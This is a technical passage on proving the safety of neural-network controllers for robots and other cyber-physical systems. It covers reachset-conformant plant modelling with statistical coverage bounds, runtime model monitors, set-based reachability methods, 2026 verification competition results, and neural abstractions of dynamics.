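A simulation relation links states instead of outputs. Whenever the plant and model are in related states and the plant takes a step, the model must be able to take a step that keeps their states related. This is the strictest of the common relations, and it also transfers properties written in temporal logic, such as "after every alarm, the arm stops within a second". But it requires access to the full state, and Liu considers it needlessly restrictive when a system has many states and the proof depends on only a few outputs.

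Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce every complete output sequence of the plant, but places no requirement on the states. Any property that holds for all the model's output sequences then also holds for the plant's. However, the model must reproduce each whole recording with a single sequence of disturbances. According to Lützow and Althoff, this is usually possible only approximately, which makes the resulting models much less useful for verification.

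Reachset conformance applies to each time step separately. A model whose output either stays at 0 forever or stays at 1 forever is reachset-conformant to a plant whose output jumps from 0 to 1, because the model can reach both values at every step, but it can't reproduce the jump. The property "the output never exceeds 1" therefore carries over from the model to the plant, but "the output never changes" does not. Similarly, a limit on contact force applies at each instant and carries over, while a limit on how long a robot may press on someone spans many instants and may not. An engineer can still handle the second limit by adding a clock for the pressing time as another output that the model has to enclose.

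In set-membership identification, by contrast, the engineer fixes the form of the model and a bound on its error in advance, and the method computes all parameter values that agree with the data. Suppose the form is x⁺ = ax + w and the plant has moved from 1 to 0.88 once and from 1 to 0.93 another time. No value of a fits both observations if the engineer assumes |w| ≤ 0.01, but every a from 0.83 to 0.98 fits if the assumed bound is 0.1. The result depends heavily on a bound that is hard to justify beforehand. Liu adds that these methods treat the parameters as constant, while reachability analysis lets them vary over time, so the methods' results don't directly give a model for a safety proof.

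### The identification procedure

Reachset-conformant identification computes the bound from the data. Finding the best equations and the best bound together is intractable, so Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proceed in three steps. They choose a nominal model without uncertainty, insert bounded unknowns w into its equations, and calibrate the set W from which w may come. The last step solves

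minimise Σₘ Σₖ size(Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model))  subject to  yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ∈ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model) for all m and k,

where m numbers the recorded runs and yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the output measured at step k of run m. Without the minimisation, a model that allows everything would qualify, and nobody could prove anything with it.

Take x⁺ = 0.9x + w, and suppose that three recorded transitions have residuals (measured next state minus 0.9x) of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. The smallest interval that contains them is W = [−0.02, 0.03]. From x = 1, the next state lies in [0.88, 0.93]. One step later, it lies in

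[0.9·0.88 − 0.02, 0.9·0.93 + 0.03] = [0.772, 0.867].

The interval gets wider with each step, but its width never exceeds 0.5 because the factor 0.9 shrinks the earlier uncertainty each time. If a later transition has a residual of 0.05, the plant moves from 1 to 0.95, which is outside [0.88, 0.93]. The model is then no longer conformant, and any proof that relied on it no longer applies to the plant.

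With several unknowns, W is usually a zonotope, a set of the form

W = {c + β₁g₁ + … + βᵥgᵥ : |βⱼ| ≤ αⱼ}.

The engineer chooses the directions gⱼ, and the program computes how far W extends along each of them, the scaling factors αⱼ. This calibration is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and solvers reliably find the global optimum of such problems. To see why it is linear, let Dₖᵢ be the matrix that gives the effect of the disturbance at step i on the output at step k. With c = 0, the gap between a measurement and the nominal prediction has to equal

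Σᵢ Σⱼ Dₖᵢgⱼβᵢⱼ  with  −αⱼ ≤ βᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼ.

The size of the reachable set, measured as half the sum of the side lengths of its bounding box, is Σᵢ Σⱼ |Dₖᵢgⱼ|αⱼ, summed over the outputs. The unknowns α and β are never multiplied together. Each measurement gets its own β, so different disturbance histories may explain steps 5 and 6 of the same recording, which trace conformance wouldn't allow.

For nonlinear plants, the program linearises the model around the predicted trajectory and calibrates W on the linearised model. The verification tool later adds a set that contains the linearisation error. This set includes zero, so adding it can only enlarge the reachable sets, which still contain all the measurements.

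### White, grey and black boxes

Identifying a white-box model takes only the linear program. For grey-box models, whose unknown parameters can enter the predictions in complicated ways, Lützow and Althoff tried two approaches. The first searches over the parameters and solves a linear program for every candidate. The second looks for parameters that make the largest prediction errors small, then solves one linear program. Neither is guaranteed to find the best parameters. If the final linear program has a solution, the model still encloses all the identification data, but poor parameters make its reachable sets larger.

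For black-box models, Lützow and Althoff used genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, then repeatedly recombines and mutates those that fit best. They note that a neural network could replace the formula. A formula with small prediction errors can still have enormous reachable sets, for example because it divides by a quantity that comes close to zero for some input. That input may be missing from a handful of recordings but can easily lie in the set of inputs used to compute the reachable sets. In the last generations, their method therefore selects formulas by the size of their reachable sets.

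They compared the methods on simulated systems, where the true uncertainty is known, using 100 test suites of 20 test cases for the white-box and grey-box methods. In the table, a size of 1 means that the reachable sets are as small as those of the true model. A failure means that the method found no conformant model or the size exceeded 100, and the averages exclude failures.

| Method | Average size | Failures | Time |
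|---|---|---|---|
| White box | 1.00 | 0% | 0.09 s |
| White box, uncertainty only added to the output | 1.88 | 0% | 0.10 s |
| Grey box, parameters first | 1.02 | 4% | 12.6 s |
| Grey box, parameters first, by least squares | 1.16 | 0.25% | 5.0 s |
| Grey box, nested search | 1.49 | 11.5% | 20.7 s |
| Black box, selected by reachable sets at the end | 6.53 | 0.12% | 220 s |
| Black box, selected by squared error only | 12.68 | 29.6% | 181 s |

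Where the engineer inserts the uncertainty matters. When the true uncertainty was in the equations but the model included only an error added to the output, some models failed to enclose new test data. The black-box results cover only two nonlinear systems, and each run also used 1,600 additional test cases for training.

The same paper includes a test with EDGAR, an automated research vehicle. Lützow and Althoff identified the uncertainty from 84 runs of six time steps and checked it on 304 other runs of ten steps. The white-box model enclosed 98.9% of the new measurements and the grey-box model 93.6%. These percentages are per time step, but a safety proof needs the model to enclose the whole run. About 33 of the 3,040 measurements were outside the white-box sets, so if each came from a different run, about one run in nine left the model's reachable set. Tripling the uncertainty enclosed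 every measurement, but that factor came from looking at the validation data.

### How likely the next run is to fit

The toy interval [−0.02, 0.03] contains all three residuals, but this is no accident, since the program chose it to do so. To say anything about the fourth residual, we need an assumption about how it relates to the first three. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the values is equally likely. Among n + 1 exchangeable residuals without ties, the newest is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the smallest with the same probability. It falls outside the interval spanned by the others in exactly these two cases, so

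P(miss) = 2/(n + 1).

That is 50% for three residuals and 2% for 99. To reach one in a million, an engineer would need about two million residuals.

A proof usually covers many steps, and the risk that the plant leaves the model at least once grows quickly with their number. If we calibrate the interval on 99 residuals and then run the plant for another 50 steps, all 50 new residuals fit only if the largest and the smallest of all 149 are among the first 99. The probability of this is (99/149)·(98/148), or 44%, so the plant is more likely than not to leave the model during those 50 steps.

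Residuals along one trajectory often aren't exchangeable, because brakes heat up, batteries drain, and a gust of wind affects many consecutive steps. In the toy data, the residuals rise from −0.02 to 0.03. If the cause is a slow drift, the next one will probably be larger still, and the chance of a miss is close to 100% instead of 50%. The controller also steers the plant from one region of the state space to another, and the model may fit some regions worse than others.

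The remedy is to count whole runs. Lützow and colleagues treat all the outputs of one run as a single data point, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, and only the runs have to be exchangeable. For n runs and p calibrated parameters, they prove that the expected probability of enclosing an entire new run is at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

An interval with two free ends has p = 2, which gives the same result as the counting argument. The proof also requires that the linear program have a unique solution and that the size of the reachable sets be measured on separate test cases. The bound holds on average over possible data sets, so an unlucky data set can give a model that covers less. Retraining the controller can also invalidate the old runs, as it does with clean trials.

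### A brake on a test bench

Lützow and colleagues applied the procedure to a car brake, in which a hydraulic unit builds pressure and a caliper presses the pads against the disc. The friction depends on temperature, moisture and wear. All eight tests used the same disc and pads. Before each test, 20 braking applications brought the surfaces into a defined condition, which was hot in some tests, wet in others and, in one, corroded after several days of storage. Each test was a single stop from 100 km/h at a constant reference pressure of 54 bar, recorded for 1.5 seconds in 100 steps.

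In the physical brake model, the pressure follows the reference after a delay of nine steps, and the pressure and the friction coefficient determine the braking torque. Six parameters represent everything the equations leave out. When these parameters were fitted to each test separately, one that governs the pressure build-up varied between 2.2 and 4.1. The best single set of parameters for tests 3 to 8 had a mean squared pressure error 8 to 16 times larger than the separate fits. The conventional solution is to use one model per operating condition, but even a coarse division of the temperatures and surface states in this study gives 96 combinations.

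Lützow and colleagues replaced them with one conformant model. They gave each of the six parameters an uncertain term and used tests 3 to 8 to calibrate the bounds on these terms. Three of the six bounds were zero. The reachable sets also enclosed the measurements from tests 1 and 2, which were not used for calibration.

Those two successes are weak evidence, since by the formula for clean trials in the first section they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The coverage bound is weak too, because with six bounds and six runs it guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The researchers also fitted the six nominal parameters to the same runs, and if we count those too, there is no guarantee at all. They say that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but that a useful guarantee needs considerably more, with varying inputs. An expected coverage of 99%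 with six bounds would take 599 runs.

Suppliers often keep a component's inner workings secret, so Lützow and colleagues also modelled the hydraulic unit as a black box. They trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured and last ten reference pressures. They then added 18 uncertain terms: one to each hidden neuron's bias (the constant it adds to its input), one to the network's output and one to the measurement. The calibration needed only two of them, at one hidden neuron and at the measurement. The resulting sets enclosed all eight recordings but were wider than those of the physical model. They used all eight recordings for both training and calibration, so there was no independent test, and with 18 bounds and eight runs the coverage formula gives a negative number.

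**Composition.** The paper's main theoretical result is that conformant models of the parts form a conformant model of the whole. For example, if the pressure model's reachable set contains the true pressure, feeding the entire set into a conformant friction model gives a set of torques that contains the true torque. The same argument works for parts that run in parallel, and for feedback loops if each input depends only on earlier outputs, because we can then go through the loop one time step at a time.

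The whole model can miss a run only if at least one part misses it, so the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks. This gives the same formula as before, with p as the total number of parameters in all the parts. For five components with three variants each, engineers would have to identify 15 component models instead of testing 243 complete systems. For the brake, Lützow and colleagues connected the network to a separately calibrated friction model and obtained a conformant prediction of the torque without further calibration, but the reachable set was wider than that of the physical model, whose uncertainties they had calibrated jointly.

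The theorem matters for neural controllers because a closed loop is a feedback connection in which the controller is known exactly. However, the theorem assumes that each part is conformant for every input it may receive inside the loop. All eight brake tests used the same constant reference pressure, so the study has no data for the commands a neural controller would send if it varied the pressure.

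**Changes to the design.** When a component changes, the engineer can often keep the equations and update only W. The new set W′ must enclose the new data and satisfy W′ ⊇ λW, where λ expresses how much the engineer trusts the old data. The new set contains all of the old one if λ = 1, and the old data have no influence if λ = 0. If there are no measurements of the changed system yet, the engineer can enlarge W by a margin based on experience, but this carries no statistical guarantee.

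The researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller and recorded one new test. The pressure rose faster and left the old model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. After an update with λ = 0.99, the new sets enclosed the whole recording. The update raised the first bound from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. A single run can disprove a model, as it did here, but it is far too little to show that the updated model is right.

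### When the model proves wrong in operation

Liu proposes to keep checking conformance while the robot works and to trigger a fail-safe action if the check fails. For the toy plant, the monitor would compute x⁺ − 0.9x after every step and raise an alarm if the result is outside [−0.02, 0.03]. The alarm comes only after the violation. If the plant has just jumped from 1 to 0.95 and the unsafe region begins at 0.94, the alarm is too late, so the original proof needs some margin. The fail-safe action also needs its own proof, which can't rely on the bound that has just failed.

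For models written as differential equations, an algorithm called ModelPlex derives such monitors automatically, together with a proof that they are correct. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, show the result for a car that can either accelerate at a rate A or coast. The controller monitor checks that the chosen acceleration a is A or 0. The model monitor checks the motion that follows during a time t:

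v⁺ = v + a·t,  p⁺ = p + v·t + a·t²/2,

where v is the speed and p the position. Real sensors would violate these exact equations constantly, so a practical model also needs a disturbance term.

After a violation, Fulton and Platzer no longer restrict the learner to actions with a safety proof, because the proof no longer applies. They tested this on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, a controller trained without monitors crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states, and the one trained with monitors never crashed. But the monitored controller lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states, so it was safe without being much use as a cruise control. (The unmonitored one was no better, and kept a steady distance from only 72 starting states.)

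In a second experiment, the simulation moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, which the model didn't allow for. The monitored controller then crashed from 5 starting states and the unmonitored one from 10,561. Fulton and Platzer, who call their experiments preliminary, also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes. When disturbances had a probability of 50%, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34.

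A controller that can choose any action after observations contradict its model has no safety guarantee. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) therefore starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, the program discards the candidates that contradict the last observation and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones.

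For example, suppose b in the plant x⁺ = x + b·u from the first section is either 1 or 2.5, the state is 1, and states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The program forbids u = −1.3, which would be safe if b = 1 but would lead to −2.25 if b = 2.5. It allows u = −1, which leads to 0 if b = 1 and to −1.5 if b = 2.5. Both states are safe, and the result shows which value of b is correct. The program can then use that value and choose from more commands.

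Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe if one of the candidates is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. The accurate candidate never contradicts an observation, so it stays on the list and its safety condition always applies. The program can also choose actions that distinguish between the candidates, as u = −1 does. If such an action is available in every state, the program eventually eliminates all the wrong candidates. The argument depends on having an accurate model on the list. If b is 3.2, the command u = −1 takes the state to −2.2, and the plant is already unsafe by the time the program can rule out both candidates.

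To make it more likely that the list contains an accurate model, Fulton and Platzer generate candidates by systematically changing a model they have already verified. One change adds a disturbance term, another replaces an unknown parameter with a measured value, and a third makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle. Each change also adapts the control rule and the safety proof, and a theorem prover checks the new proof.

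They tested the method on the cruise control again, this time with an unknown factor that multiplied the relative acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while their earlier one had 204, and it collected more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then pass a pedestrian who might continue along the pavement or step onto the crossing. The program restored the full list of candidates at the start of each task, because a candidate it had ruled out at the intersection might be correct at the crossing. Both simulations were designed to satisfy the theorem's main assumption, so they don't show how often an engineer's list would contain an accurate model of a real machine.

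## Bounding a neural controller inside the control loop

The models in the previous section enclose the plant's behavior. The controller needs no identification because engineers know its weights exactly. It is still hard to bound because a proof requires propagating a whole set of states through the network, then the plant, then the network again.

Let X₀ be the set of initial states and take the model as given. In every control period k, a verification tool does the following:

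1. It computes a set Uₖ that contains N(x) for every x in Xₖ.
2. It computes a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period, for all these states and commands and all disturbances the model allows, and checks whether this set touches the unsafe set E.
3. It takes the states at the end of the period as Xₖ₊₁ and starts again.

Anything superfluous in Xₖ₊₁ goes back into the network, so a small excess in one period can grow into a large one after fifty.

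Real controllers give the tool more to track. Clavière and colleagues allow the network up to a full period to compute each command, so a command based on one sample takes effect only at the next, and the tool has to include the previous command in the state. Their controller also chooses among five fixed turn rates by comparing scores. If the possible scores of two turn rates overlap, the tool has to follow both. Over 20 periods there could be 5²⁰ command sequences, or about 95 trillion, although most of them never arise.

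### Why exact answers are expensive

Checking a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, as noted in the first section. The hard part of the proof is showing that such networks can encode logic puzzles.

Take a list of m clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where every variable is true (1) or false (0). Deciding whether some assignment makes all the clauses true is a classic NP-complete problem, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. A single neuron can evaluate the clause above:

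c = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

This is 0 if x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ = 0, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 for every other assignment. The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so we also give each input x a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties, so it reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A tool that could quickly decide whether the output of any such network always stays below m could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

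Verification time can grow exponentially because each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear, and a linear program can check the property. But a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of these patterns cannot occur for a given set of inputs, and good tools use much of their computation to rule them out.

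### The two-neuron loop, bounded three ways

The two-neuron network u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always returns −x. With the plant x⁺ = x + b·u and b = 1, the next state is exactly 0. We can compare this exact value with the bounds a tool computes for x in [−1, 1].

**Interval arithmetic**, the crude method from the first section, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. It puts u in [−1, 1] and x⁺ in [−2, 2], because it does not track how u depends on x. Engineers call this the dependency problem.

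**A linear relaxation** encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For z in [−1, 1], the ReLU curve lies below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5,

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

For the upper bound on u, we subtract the lower line of ReLU(x) and add the upper line of ReLU(−x). For the lower bound, we do the opposite:

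−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5.

The bounds are still written in terms of x, so the x terms cancel when we add the plant's own x, and x⁺ lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Repeating the calculation halves the interval at every step, while interval arithmetic doubles it.

**Splitting with symbolic tracking** gives the exact answer. If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so u = −x and x⁺ = x − x = 0. If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so x⁺ is again 0. Both the splitting and the symbolic tracking are necessary. If we split at 0 but use plain intervals, [0, 1] gives u in [−1, 0] and x⁺ in [−1, 1]. With n equal pieces, intervals give x⁺ in [−2/n, 2/n], so bounding x⁺ to within ±0.01 takes 200 pieces. That is manageable for one state variable, but four would require 200⁴ = 1.6 billion pieces.

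The slope α matters more than one might expect. For other values of b, the same steps give

x⁺ ≤ (1 − b(α + ½))·x + b/2,

and the lower bound mirrors it. At b = 1.8 the real loop is safe, since |x| shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. But α = 0.5 gives a bound of 1.7, and the computed set grows until it touches the unsafe region. With α = 1/b − ½ ≈ 0.06, the factor in front of x is zero and the bound is 0.9, which proves the loop safe forever. If we had instead chosen α to get the tightest limits on the command alone, we would have picked α = 0, and the computed interval would never have shrunk. The best way to simplify the network therefore depends on the plant behind it.

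### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, linear bound propagation starts at the output and works backwards. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, the tool replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the layer before, and the tool repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. The result has the form

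Ax + c ≤ u ≤ A′x + c′.

The method needs little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. It loses everything about the controller that a pair of straight lines can't express, so its bounds are loose. The looseness compounds with depth, because the lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, and the tool has only bounds on that range.

The program α,β-CROWN combines this method with an automatic search for good slopes. It took first place in the yearly contest for tools that check networks on their own, without a plant, which is described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the program uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, for instance by whether some neuron is on or off, computes tighter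 bounds for both, and continues with any that remain open. How well this works depends on how early the program can discard cases. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers say that also discarding parts of cases can cut the running time by more than half for networks that certify a controller's stability.

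**Zonotopes** keep links by giving every source of uncertainty its own symbol. Write x = β₁ with β₁ in [−1, 1]. A ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 1] becomes half its input plus 0.25, plus a new symbol for the error:

ReLU(x) = 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂
ReLU(−x) = −0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₃.

Then u = −β₁ − 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃ and x⁺ = −0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The symbol β₁ has cancelled, and β₂ and β₃ can still cancel later. But a network with 192 hidden neurons can add 9,600 symbols in 50 control steps, so tools regularly replace many small terms with a box, which discards their dependence on everything else.

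**Star sets** have the same form as zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the symbols. A tool can therefore split at each kink and record each case as a constraint. In the example, one star has β₁ ≥ 0 and the other β₁ ≤ 0, and x⁺ is exactly 0 in both. With this splitting, star sets are exact for a ReLU network with a linear plant, but the number of stars can double with every neuron that may be on or off. To avoid this, the tool can keep each of these neurons in a triangle, where the output is at least 0, at least the input and no higher than the upper line. In the example, the triangle gives [−0.5, 0.5] again. Finding a star's limits requires solving a linear program instead of the simple sum used for a zonotope.

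### Polynomials that link state and command

Most plants are nonlinear. The usual remedy is a Taylor model, a polynomial p plus an interval I that contains everything the polynomial misses.

The pendulum that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) include in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* has the equation θ″ = 2·sin θ + 8T, where θ is the angle and T the torque that the network commands. It starts with θ between 1 and 1.175. On this range

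sin θ ∈ 0.885 + 0.465·(θ − 1.0875) + [−0.004, 0.004].

Interval arithmetic would give sin θ as 0.88 ± 0.04, which is ten times as uncertain and doesn't record how sin θ depends on θ. The remainder of this straight-line approximation grows with the square of the range, so halving the range of starting angles cuts the remainder to a quarter. This is why tools often split the initial states into many small boxes.

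To cover the continuous motion during a control period, the tool guesses a polynomial in time and in the starting state, adds an interval, and inserts the guess into the integral form of the equation,

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s(τ), u) dτ.

If the right-hand side stays inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the guess contains the true motion. Otherwise the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step and tries again.

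The network's commands must now be expressed as functions of the same starting state, or the link is lost where the network meets the plant. Verisig does this by describing the network with differential equations, as if it were part of the plant. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The function g(t) = σ(t·z) therefore starts at ½, obeys g′ = z·g(1 − g) and reaches σ(z) at t = 1. Each layer of neurons becomes a system that evolves for one unit of artificial time, so the program that handles the plant can handle the network too. This method needs an extra state variable for every neuron, and a ReLU has no smooth equation of this kind.

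ReachNN fits one polynomial to the entire controller without analyzing the network's layers. It works for any activation function, but fitting the polynomial requires evaluating the network at every point of a grid. With four points per axis, a controller with 12 inputs needs about 17 million evaluations. POLAR avoids the grid by passing Taylor models through the network layer by layer, so it only has to approximate each neuron's activation function, which has one variable. The polynomials get longer with every layer, so POLAR moves their high-order terms into the remainder. Those terms lose their polynomial link to the starting state, although POLAR tracks the remainders symbolically to slow their growth.

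Current tools combine these methods in different ways. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but uses zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both, which preserve nonlinear relationships because they also allow products of symbols such as β₁² or β₁β₂.

### Making the controller smaller

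All these methods analyze the original network neuron by neuron. A tool can also start by replacing the controller with a smaller one that has a guaranteed bound on its error relative to the original.

One way is to merge similar neurons. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and take

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(1.8x₁ − 0.8x₂),  u = h₁ + h₂.

Both neurons push u upwards. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight for each input, 2 and −0.8, and the sum of the outgoing weights:

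ū = 2·ReLU(2x₁ − 0.8x₂).

Since the inputs are never negative, larger weights cannot lower the result, so ū ≥ u everywhere. Any upper limit that holds for the small network therefore also holds for the original. The largest value of ū is 4, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If the motor tolerates a command of 4.5, the small network, with half the neurons, is enough to prove that the original stays within that limit.

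If the motor's limit is 3.9, the small network's output exceeds it at that point. The tool then runs the original network on the same inputs and gets 3.8, which is within the limit. The counterexample is therefore spurious, so the tool undoes the merge and tries again. If many neurons were merged, it splits those that contributed most to the spurious counterexample. In an unlucky case it splits them all, and merging only made the verification slower.

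A plant can respond badly to commands that are too low as well as too high, so a closed loop also needs a second merged network whose output always stays below the original's. Taking the smaller weights gives 2·ReLU(1.8x₁ − x₂), which is 3.6 at the critical point. Neurons that push the command in opposite directions can't be merged, so merging saves nothing in our two-neuron controller.

Interval-weighted networks represent both bounds in one network. The merged neuron has incoming weights [1.8, 2] and [−1, −0.8], and for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the output is the interval [3.6, 4]. In a control loop, this abstraction also loses the information that the original weights stay the same in every period. It allows a different value from each interval in each period, so it includes controllers whose weights change between periods.

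The polynomial in ReachNN is also an abstraction of the controller if it comes with an error band. Suppose a tool has found the polynomial p(x) = −x for our two-neuron controller but hasn't proved that it is exact. The tool compares the polynomial with the network at sample points 0.01 apart and finds no difference. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every state is within 0.005 of a sample, so they differ by at most (1 + 1)·0.005 = 0.01 anywhere. With b = 1, the next state lies within ±0.01 of zero. This bound is far tighter than the one from the linear relaxation, and with a single input it takes only 201 runs of the network.

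An error band on the command accumulates over control periods, as a model's one-step error does, so an abstraction that looks accurate on the network alone can still be too coarse for a long run of the loop.

### What the tools managed in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for control loops with neural controllers. In 2026, according to Sasaki and colleagues, four tools tried 12 benchmarks on identical hardware. The plants have two to twelve state variables, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table gives the time each of three tools needed for a proof.

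| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid body, attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Mobile robot, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Mobile robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
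| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no result listed | no proof |

The two mobile-robot controllers are the same size and have the same task of driving around an obstacle to a goal. CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with standard training as on the one with robust training. Robust training updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single states, which favours networks that keep those sets small. This speedup is probably the most useful result in the competition for anyone who can still choose how to train the controller.

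On the quadrotor, the results depended heavily on how each tool represents sets. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while CORA finished in half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

No tool solved the full docking task, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this speed limit, the only nonlinear specification among the tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grows very rapidly over time regardless of the specification, even though the simulated trajectories show no such growth. JuliaReach found a proof when the range of starting speeds was halved.

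Verifying the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, also remains an open problem for the full set of starting states. The system has only four state variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so the tool must go through the loop 500 times. CORA proved the specification in under four minutes for starting ranges 40% as wide, which make up about 2.6% of the full set's volume.

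The tools are also good at finding real failures. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 7 seconds or less to show that the airplane controller violates its specification. They first look for a bad trajectory by simulation or try an extreme starting state. CORA and JuliaReach then compute a guaranteed enclosure of that single trajectory, so that rounding errors can't cause a false report of a violation.

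Some verdicts depend on parts of the loop outside the network. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it for a period. Under this assumption, the single-pendulum controller fails, although the other three tools prove it safe with held commands. In an aircraft benchmark, the network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the specification should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools checked only fixed rules for the pilot's choice. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

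Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. The list of solved and unsolved cases hardly changed, but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Networks without a plant, and robots in use

Tools that check a network in isolation are tested on much larger networks. The largest benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose these sizes, and a benchmark's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it. The problems are also easier in one respect, because each usually involves a single pass through the network, such as checking whether small changes to one image can alter its label.

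These competitions also test whether the verifiers are right. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny margin, so "safe" and "unsafe" could in principle both count as correct for the same case. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly before it could overrule another tool's proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network and declares a property true if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. Developers wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. A good score makes serious bugs in such a tool less likely, but it can't rule them out.

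The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 parameters by our count of its layers, and the docking controller about 68,000. A typical learned walking controller for a four-legged robot has about 50 inputs and three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, for a total of roughly 190,000 parameters. OpenVLA, a 2024 robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, has about 7 billion, or 750,000 times as many as the quadrotor's controller. Because its input includes camera images, a closed-loop proof would also need a model of how every reachable state looks in the image.

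Parameter counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a tool can fail on a small network with only four state variables, as in the cart-pole and docking benchmarks. A long horizon or a plant that amplifies errors may make verification harder than adding another layer would. None of the 12 benchmarks has contact forces that switch on and off, so they don't yet test the tools on a robot that touches anything.

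## Neural networks as certified abstractions of dynamics

The tools in the previous section take the plant's equations as given, and sometimes the equations are what defeats them. Water runs out of a hole in a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the water level. With a constant inflow, the level x in one benchmark follows

ẋ = 1.5 − √x,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so a tool that bounds the motion with derivatives fails if the tank starts almost empty.

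Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, automatically replace such an equation with a small ReLU network plus a bounded disturbance that covers the network's error. They call the combination a neural abstraction. The network approximates the plant, like the learned models described earlier, but here the equations are known, so a program can prove a bound on the worst-case error instead of measuring the average error.

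### Why the abstraction keeps every trajectory

Suppose the plant obeys ẋ = f(x) + d, where the disturbance d never exceeds δ in size. (For the tank, δ is zero.) Choose a region X of states. The network N is a neural abstraction of the plant on X, with error bound ε, if

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every x in X.

The tool then analyses ẋ = N(x) + d′ with ‖d′‖ ≤ ε instead of the original equation.

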